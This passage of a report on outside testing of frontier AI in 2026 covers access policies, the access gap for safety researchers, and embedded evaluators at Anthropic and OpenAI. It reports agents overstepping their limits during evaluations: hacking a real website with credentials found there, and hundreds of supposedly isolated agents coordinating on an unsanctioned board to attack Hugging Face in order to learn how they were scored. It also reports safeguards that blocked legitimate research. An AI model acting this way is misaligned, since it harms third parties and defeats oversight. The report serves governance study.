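AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. The instructions did not explain how the agents could use the internet, and errors in some runs made the task seem impossible by the intended route. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AISI, 2026), treated the model's failure to respect limits as a contributing cause alongside the weak environment.

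In a separate incident, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for OpenAI and others, told models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and used credentials that it found there. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other companies' models in the same environment.

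Meta disclosed a similar case in August. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported that one of Meta's unfinished models had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access.

### What AISI and OpenAI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened control over internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reviewed its test design. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The work took several AISI teams about two months, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

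OpenAI promised on August 4 to review how it handles outside testing. The review would cover isolation, credential handling, live monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI announced stricter scrutiny of risky tests, but no general cut in evaluators' access.

Three days later, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, its next model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, reported that OpenAI would also share security recommendations with its testing partners. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from September 3 includes alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, which shows that outside testing continued.

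On September 22 OpenAI set out terms that let outside assessors examine training and internal evaluation as well as finished models. The terms also tightened the conditions for this work. Assessors might have to do the most sensitive work in OpenAI's offices, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

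### Prudence or less scrutiny?

Most of the security specialists Muncaster quoted were discussing the Astra pause, but their disagreement applies to evaluators too. Matt Sayar of ArmorCode welcomed the caution. Nick Mo of Ridge Security objected that criminals already have open models without safeguards, so limiting access mainly hurts legitimate users. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security said companies could not be trusted to police themselves and needed "meaningful oversight and accountability". If Strand is right, a company that restricts outside testers for security reasons also weakens the check on its own conduct.

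In May, before the incidents, Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluators needed deeper, white-box access to counter models' ability to recognise tests. The first recommendation in RUSI's web summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's November pilot for outside researchers appeared much more restrictive than the access its chief executive had promised.

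The incidents involved open network connections, disabled filters, unclear instructions and a lack of live monitoring. Stricter rules in these areas address what went wrong, although they can make a test less realistic, since a real attacker would have internet access. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that an evaluator leaked weights or misused access to the model's internals, so the incidents give developers no new reason to withhold activations or fine-tuning from evaluators who work in a closed environment.

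Deeper access might also help explain such incidents. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. Investigators would have more evidence if they could examine the models' activations for signs that the agents thought they were being tested but didn't say so.

The new safeguards also favour large evaluators. A government institute with its own security team needed two months to resume most of its work, and a small university group may be unable to meet the same standard. A shared testing environment with built-in network controls and live monitoring would let a funder pay for that security once and make it available to many groups.

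## 2024–2026: deciding which parties may use the strongest models

Security controls govern how outsiders use a model after someone has decided to give them access. For years this decision mattered mainly for unreleased versions and model internals, because anyone could pay to use the best models on sale. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model from the public and offered it to about 50 organisations.

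### Proposals for a written procedure

Two papers from late 2024 had asked developers to prepare for such decisions. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) objected that developers decided who got what access in an ad hoc and opaque way. For example, OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed wanted each developer to publish a "Responsible Access Policy" with a procedure for granting and withdrawing access.

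Under the procedure, the developer would assess the style of access, such as a chat window, fine-tuning or a copy of the weights, separately from the group that receives it. It would test what the model can do under each style and how easily users can defeat the safeguards, and estimate each group's goals, skill, time and resources. An "Access Assessment Matrix" would then pair each style with each group. If the evidence on a group was unclear, the developer could first let that group use the model through a closely monitored interface.

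Suppose novices using a model through a chat window complete 5% of the steps in a test of dangerous laboratory work, and 40% if the model is fine-tuned. The developer might offer chat access to everyone but let only government institutes and a few vetted laboratories fine-tune the model. A single risk rating for the model would not show why the two kinds of access have different rules.

Kembery and Reed also wanted developers to commit in advance to offering a new style of access only with a clear case that it was safe, to state which results would make them extend or withdraw access, and to name who was accountable. Developers would be most careful with downloadable weights.

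In *Position Paper* (2024), Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson distinguished five groups that could be given access to AI models: a developer's own staff, governments and their AI institutes, trusted auditors and industry partners, research communities, and the public. They thought earlier work had concentrated too much on the public. They asked companies to publish criteria for extending, withdrawing and refusing access within 12 months. They proposed that after 18 months governments consider making such policies compulsory and helping people who lost access they relied on.

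Neither paper tested its procedure on a real model, and the matrix does not settle how to weigh delayed safety research against a small chance of misuse. Kembery and Reed also warned that if companies carried out a policy badly, it could reduce demand for legislation without improving their decisions. In June 2026, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* still described access standards as fragmented and ad hoc.

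### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed attackers to crash machines running it.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for this work, compared with the $1,000 awards it typically offers outside safety researchers.

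In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that an attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access too, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

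This criterion suits a programme for protecting software, but it leaves out most safety researchers. A ten-person group that studies deception in AI models would not qualify, even with excellent computer security, because it does not maintain code that 100 million people rely on. Anthropic named safety testers among its priorities for a later expansion.

Anthropic partly met the 2024 proposals. It gave detailed evidence of what the model could do and, two months later, a reason for its choice of partners. The announcements did not explain how it ranked candidates or how a rejected organisation could appeal.

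### Schemes for verified defenders

OpenAI admitted more people than Anthropic did and checked who they were. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, with Anthropic's much smaller group of users. Users who pass stricter checks in OpenAI's programme get models that refuse fewer requests.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a request for an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break into a system. The flaw in the example is already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses the request. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit and tests it on a demonstration program, but will not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is for a smaller group that includes authorised testers, will also run it against a live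 system. OpenAI trained this model mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking.

Verified status can make little difference to some requests. In August OpenAI divided its wider Daybreak programme into two tiers. The lower tier, Blue, removed the cyber filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, while the upper tier, Red, provided a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported how often each version answered requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login:

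| Version | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as sold to the public | 1.5% |
| The same model in Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red | 95% |

Removing the filters barely changed the result, presumably because the model's training still made it refuse. Blue may work well for ordinary defence, which these requests did not represent. But a safety researcher negotiating for a model "without guardrails" should ask whether the developer means the filters, the training or both.

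Anthropic also moved towards verification. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants have been able to choose from three tiers since October 6. For the lowest, Defense Access, an individual shows a government identity document and describes the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent report or client reference. Specialized Access covers attacks on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

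These rules are much closer than Glasswing was to what Kembery and Reed proposed. They specify the eligible groups, the required evidence and the target times, and rejected applicants can reapply after a week. However, Anthropic keeps "sole discretion" to withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also requires most participants to let it retain their data, so a group using this route to evaluate Claude would have to show Anthropic its test questions.

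Another method gives customers a model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers cannot ask the scanner for an exploit. This is a sensible way to protect a hospital's software, but it is useless to anyone studying how Mythos behaves, because the tool hides most of that behaviour.

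### The US government's part

On June 2, 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary program that includes a classified test of models' hacking abilities. If a model passes the test's threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before any "trusted partner" receives the model.

The threshold is not public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for trusted partners.

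Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos whose filters passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. To comply with the order, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers.

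According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, and outsiders could not check it because the government stayed silent.

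The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would be awkward for a university laboratory, where an American doctoral student might keep access to a model that a foreign colleague on the same project had lost.

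### The November pause, and who can use what

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on November 30, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause will last until the company has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026).

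Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current models would stay available and that over 100 technical staff would move to other work, including alignment. The training delay means that Anthropic's own staff must also wait for a stronger model, whereas the release pause could let them use new models that the public cannot buy.

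In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) noted that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for laws requiring government agencies or licensed organisations to test models, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

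The table shows the main arrangements in early December 2026, except that the OpenAI entries date from August.

| Party | Model version | Safeguards removed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Claude Fable 5.2 | None | Anthropic |
| Verified security teams and individuals | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Some blocks on defensive work, such as analysing malware | Anthropic |
| Verified attack testers, up to 75 people per organisation | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Also some blocks on authorised break-ins and writing exploits | Anthropic |
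| Testers of critical systems, up to 25 people per organisation | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Also some blocks on the most severe techniques | Anthropic, with the US government |
| Verified life scientists | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Some limits on biology | Anthropic |
| Defenders in Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber filters around the model | OpenAI |
| Defenders in Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Most refusals of advanced security work | OpenAI |
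| US government, before release | Models above a classified threshold | Not public | The NSA's director applies the threshold; developers choose whether to take part |
| Outside safety researchers | The public model, or a version negotiated for one project | Depends on the agreement | The developer, case by case |

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so Anthropic no longer has to keep a separate, more capable model for vetted users. It can instead vary the safeguards by user. A tier for safety researchers would therefore need rules and staff, but no new model.

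### The access gap

In mid-2026 some safety researchers began pressing for "parity", meaning that outsiders should have nearly the same models and tools as a developer's employees. They were concerned mainly with using models to speed up research, not with studying the models themselves. Under one proposed test, the gap is small if outsiders would rather work 20% faster with their current model than switch to the one employees use.

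The gap has five possible causes, which the table lists from most to least serious according to the mid-2026 case for parity.

| Cause | What happens | Would more money help? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | The developer keeps a model for its staff and chosen partners | No |
| Delay | The public gets the model months after the staff | No |
| Safeguards | Filters block legitimate research or send it to a weaker model | No, researchers need an exemption |
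| Cost and usage limits | Staff can run the model far more than outsiders can | Yes for cost, but the developer sets the limits |
| Elicitation tools | Staff can fine-tune the model or build better software around it | Partly, if the developer sells fine-tuning |

Whether elicitation tools deserve their low rank depends on what outsiders want to do. A company presumably tunes its internal models for programming and running experiments, so an outside team doing that work loses little without these tools. But a team needs them to test whether fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability.

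A delay of a few months seemed minor when successive models differed little, but it would matter much more if AI began to accelerate its own development. Estimates drawn from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group, give the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software.

| Date in the forecast | Developer's staff | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
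|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | About 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

At these speeds, a project in February 2029 that would take an unaided team 84 weeks would take the developer's staff one week, outsiders three months behind about nine weeks, and outsiders six months behind about 25 weeks. If the developer planned to release a model in four weeks, neither outside team could finish in time to influence the release decision.

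These numbers depend on an extremely steep acceleration. If staff worked 2.2 times as fast as an unaided team and outsiders worked twice as fast as one, the delay would add only 10% to the outsiders' time. The numbers probably overstate the gap for outsiders who work on policy or conceptual questions, since AI may speed up that work less than programming. They do not apply to research that only measures how a model already on sale behaves.

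### Do safeguards block safety research?

Researchers objected to the low ranking of safeguards as a problem. One who works on control, the study of how to keep an untrustworthy model from causing harm, reported in mid-2026 that cyber safeguards had become a "huge issue", even on Opus 4.8, and that Fable refused a broader range of work. This is plausible, because researchers running control experiments often ask a model to attack a computer system to see whether their monitoring catches it.

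An evaluator pointed to a different problem, Fable's filters on AI research and development. Evaluators who could not turn them off would struggle to measure how much the model could speed up that research. The verification schemes for cybersecurity do not remove these filters.

Researchers gave conflicting accounts of whether Fable blocked work on AI training and model design. One reported that it blocked anything to do with pretraining, even on toy models, and some work on unusual model designs. Another had used it for about two million tokens of similar work, on an unusual design and several small open models, without being blocked. A third tried to provoke a refusal in conversations about AI training and got one only when the subject touched on biology.

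The first of these researchers later recalled trying only a few prompts, in a long conversation begun with another model. Something earlier in that conversation may have set off the filter. Because all these accounts come from people who chose to post them, they show that false alarms happened but not how often. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable. Its results for Fable 5.2 suggest that safeguards reduce performance only slightly in some fields. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, a difference Anthropic attributes to safeguards. The test does not measure how well the model helps with control experiments.

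Hidden safeguards are worse for researchers than visible ones. When Fable 5 came out, users saw a notice whenever their request was passed to Opus 4.8, except in cases of suspected distillation. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that AI researchers protested, and that Anthropic apologised and made the hidden switches visible two days after the release. A researcher can report that a model refused 12 of 200 requests. If the developer secretly uses a weaker model for those 12, the researcher will attribute its answers to the stronger model and reach a wrong conclusion.

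### Who should decide?

Anthropic's case for restriction depends on giving defenders time to repair their software before many other companies have models like Mythos. In June it expected this to happen within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards on those models. The Stimson Center, a think tank, expects much the same timing, citing an estimate that open models lag the frontier by six to nine months. It concludes that governments should put less effort into restricting models and more into repairing software, though it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

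The disagreement is therefore largely about how much defenders can do with the time that restricting a model gives them. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Restricting a model helps only to the extent that people install the repairs before attackers have an equally good model.

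The Stimson Center also objects that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and agencies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes one way this happens. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also depend on which models an AI company lets them use. RUSI adds that the developers are vulnerable too, because without a shared standard each negotiates with the government alone, and a company that fears retaliation would struggle to refuse a "voluntary" request.

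Advocates of parity accept that some models should not be public but want safety researchers treated more like staff. The added security risk depends on how many researchers get access. If 5,000 employees can use a model and the developer gives 100 outsiders access, the number of people who could leak or misuse it rises by 2%. The risk could rise by more if the outsiders' computers are easier to break into. But developers have their own reasons to build systems that stay secure even when someone with an employee's login is hostile, and those systems would also make it cheaper to admit outsiders.

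Other critics want to take the decision away from developers altogether. If two rival governments both ask for a model to protect their networks, choosing between them is a foreign policy decision that Anthropic's staff were not elected to make. But an outside body issued the June directive, and it did so without a published standard or detailed reasons. Moving the decision out of the company is an improvement only if the new decision-maker has to explain its choices.

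RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's rules, under which the AI Office can demand access to a model on a published legal basis. The Federation of American Scientists suggests two fixes to the order. Government-funded research centres that take no money from developers would check the NSA's standards, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria that define trusted partners by what they do. The proposal is about critical infrastructure, but the same approach could work for safety research, with criteria such as a record of published evaluations.

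### Would the proposed remedies work?

The easiest remedy is for outside groups to explain their work to sympathetic employees at an AI company, who have often arranged special access in the past. But this helps groups whose work the company values, and does little for those looking for evidence that the company is reckless.

Better security is worth having, but in 2026 a group that had spent a year on security certification would still have failed both tests for access. In April Anthropic was looking for organisations with critical software, and in June the government cared about nationality.

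A published policy would help more, and Anthropic's cyber programme offers a template. A developer could create a tier for safety research that requires proof of identity, a research plan and evidence of earlier work. The policy could specify which filters the tier removes and how soon applicants will hear back. It would be hard to write a fair rule for who counts as a safety researcher, and a strict one might exclude good newcomers, but outsiders could at least see the rule and challenge it. A single organisation could also negotiate for many small groups, so that each would not have to learn every company's procedures. A few evaluators now have employee-like access inside the companies, but this cannot extend to every university group.

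A more radical proposal would require developers to offer the public any model their employees can use. This would stop developers from withholding models or delaying their release, and prevent a company from gaining a large secret lead. It would also have given attackers access to Mythos at the same time as defenders.

Subsidised computing addresses only the cost of using a model, but that cost is not trivial. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, while Anthropic now charges $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. The table applies these prices to the earlier example of a 200-step agent, with the same 90% discount on stored text.

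| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | $67.25 | $21.52 |
| Complete runs for $1,000 | 14 | 46 |
| Evaluation with 100 tasks, five runs each | $33,625 | $10,760 |

If 20 outside groups each ran such an evaluation every month on Mythos 5.2, it would cost about $2.6 million a year in total, less than 3% of the credits Anthropic promised for Glasswing. Using the model as a research assistant around the clock would cost far more. A funder can afford the evaluations, but Glasswing's credits were valuable because they came with permission to use the model. A subsidy for safety research would need to provide both funding and permission.

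Funders could also try to buy that permission indirectly, by building a data centre and renting it to a developer only if the developer let outside researchers use its best models. AI companies need computing power badly enough that this might work, and if it did not, the funders could use the machines for other research. But the data centre would be very expensive, and the developer could not provide access if the government barred it from sharing the model.

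## 2026: evaluators placed inside AI companies

Few outsiders have the same access to models and information as a developer's own staff. In 2026 some evaluators got close to that level of access by working inside the companies. An embedded evaluator can examine training runs, internal tests and monitoring records as well as a finished model. The company still decides whether to let the evaluator in, and it has a say in what the public can read.

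### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing.

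METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it hard to shut down. An evaluator with access only to public models could not have reached this conclusion, because it depends on information about unreleased models and how well each company monitored its agents. METR described its access to all four companies together and tried not to invite comparisons between them, so readers cannot tell which company was the most open.

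METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve it, but each saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave for any reason and without public notice. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its monitoring looked bad, the public report would have described only the other four, and readers would not have known that a fifth had taken part.

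METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One commenter on the report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary pilot, and it means a company can influence a report even without a right to veto it.

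### Why the Hugging Face attack strengthened the case

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, the version a developer is about to release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, long before any such test would have taken place. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

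Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where agents run. A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. It signed an agreement with OpenAI seven weeks later.

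The incident is good evidence that testing at the end comes too late. It is weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's own employees had employee-level access and did not prevent it. An embedded team's main advantage over staff is that it has no product to ship. It might have noticed the message board or questioned the network settings, but only if it had planned to check them.

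*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, recommends that assessments start with three subjects: how a company monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls apply to them, and how well the models are aligned. The first two would have been directly relevant in July. GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

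### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Several chief executives called for embedded evaluators in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged first and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on September 12. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also made public statements.

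On September 18, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. The evaluator is independent and has full editorial control. The company does not own or govern it, does no other significant business with it, and makes no payment that depends on its findings.
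2. The company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and within a time limit.
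4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding does not depend on its goodwill.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees for the purposes of the evaluation, except to customers' sensitive data. This includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people from METR and Transluce, which do this kind of work themselves. They wanted embedded evaluation to complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

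The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, whose administration calls AI in general "Super Intelligence." According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. It also reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Hiring an auditor is a much weaker commitment than giving one the same access as an employee. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord.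 Mowshowitz pointed out that the company did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

### Five arrangements

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company supplies their hardware and workspace. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the inside of AI models.

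| Arrangement | People and duration | Systems and information | Scope | Limits on publication | Conversations with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Close to what Anthropic's risk team can use | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Narrow redactions; no veto | METR interviewed about 15 employees for its November report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence to publish what staff say |
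| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions of confidential information; possible delays | OpenAI's general protocol on confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A few models, including an internal one; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI's general protocol on confirmation |
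| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Redactions of confidential information; possible delays | OpenAI's general protocol on confirmation |

OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test the systems that monitor its agents. Anthropic works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

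### How the arrangements compare with the Forum's conditions

METR and Transluce do well on independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report, though it used free tokens. OpenAI does not pay Transluce either, but it covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Goodfire does poorly. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent check on the company.

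OpenAI partly meets the second condition by admitting four organisations with different methods. But its first assessments all concern alignment and safeguards, so none of the four is there mainly to assess, for example, biological risk. Anthropic has a wider range of evaluators but gives only METR employee-like access. If SecureBio and METR reached different conclusions about a model, readers might not know whether the two organisations had judged the same evidence differently or seen different evidence.

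The arrangements disclose their terms better than their evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo considers it essential to have the right to explain publicly what it could not assess. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to report every request for more access, OpenAI's answer, and how it affected the conclusions. Transluce will also document its conditions using AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, and give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can complain directly to that committee about access or redactions.

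But OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", which is broader than the Forum's list of permitted reasons. Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an internal model but worked on a public one, it could publish only the second result. The committee would see both results, but the public could not tell whether the committee had acted on them.

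Nobody can yet judge how well embedded evaluators are protected from retaliation, because none has published a finding that a company openly resented. Evaluators who take no payment from the company cannot lose income from it, but they need other funding and can still lose their access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests. A fuller assessment planned for early 2027 depends on an agreement the two have not finalised.

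METR's position at Anthropic is the only one of the five that seems close to the fifth condition. Altman had promised "employee level" access, NPR reported, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, chosen for each project. This may be enough for a narrow project. For instance, METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and looking closely at the largest run is a reasonable start, but this access does not let METR follow a lead into another run or another team's records.

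The short contracts also differ from the continuous assessment GovAI recommended. Four months might give Apollo time to build new tests. Transluce has six weeks, including the end-of-year holidays, and calls the project a first step.

### What employees can tell an evaluator

Under OpenAI's protocol on conversations with staff, Apollo cannot publish a claim on an employee's word alone. OpenAI must formally confirm the claim, or Apollo must establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, Apollo might check the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

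The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it gives OpenAI some control over evidence from its own critics, and it works best for events that leave records. For example, an engineer's account of a manager ignoring a warning in a meeting may be impossible to confirm.

Employees must also feel free to speak. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR,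 and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. The three also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. This discouragement could happen under either account, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Companies could reduce this problem by giving staff a written rule on what they can tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

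### METR's November report on Anthropic

The fullest test of deep access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They saw data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models.

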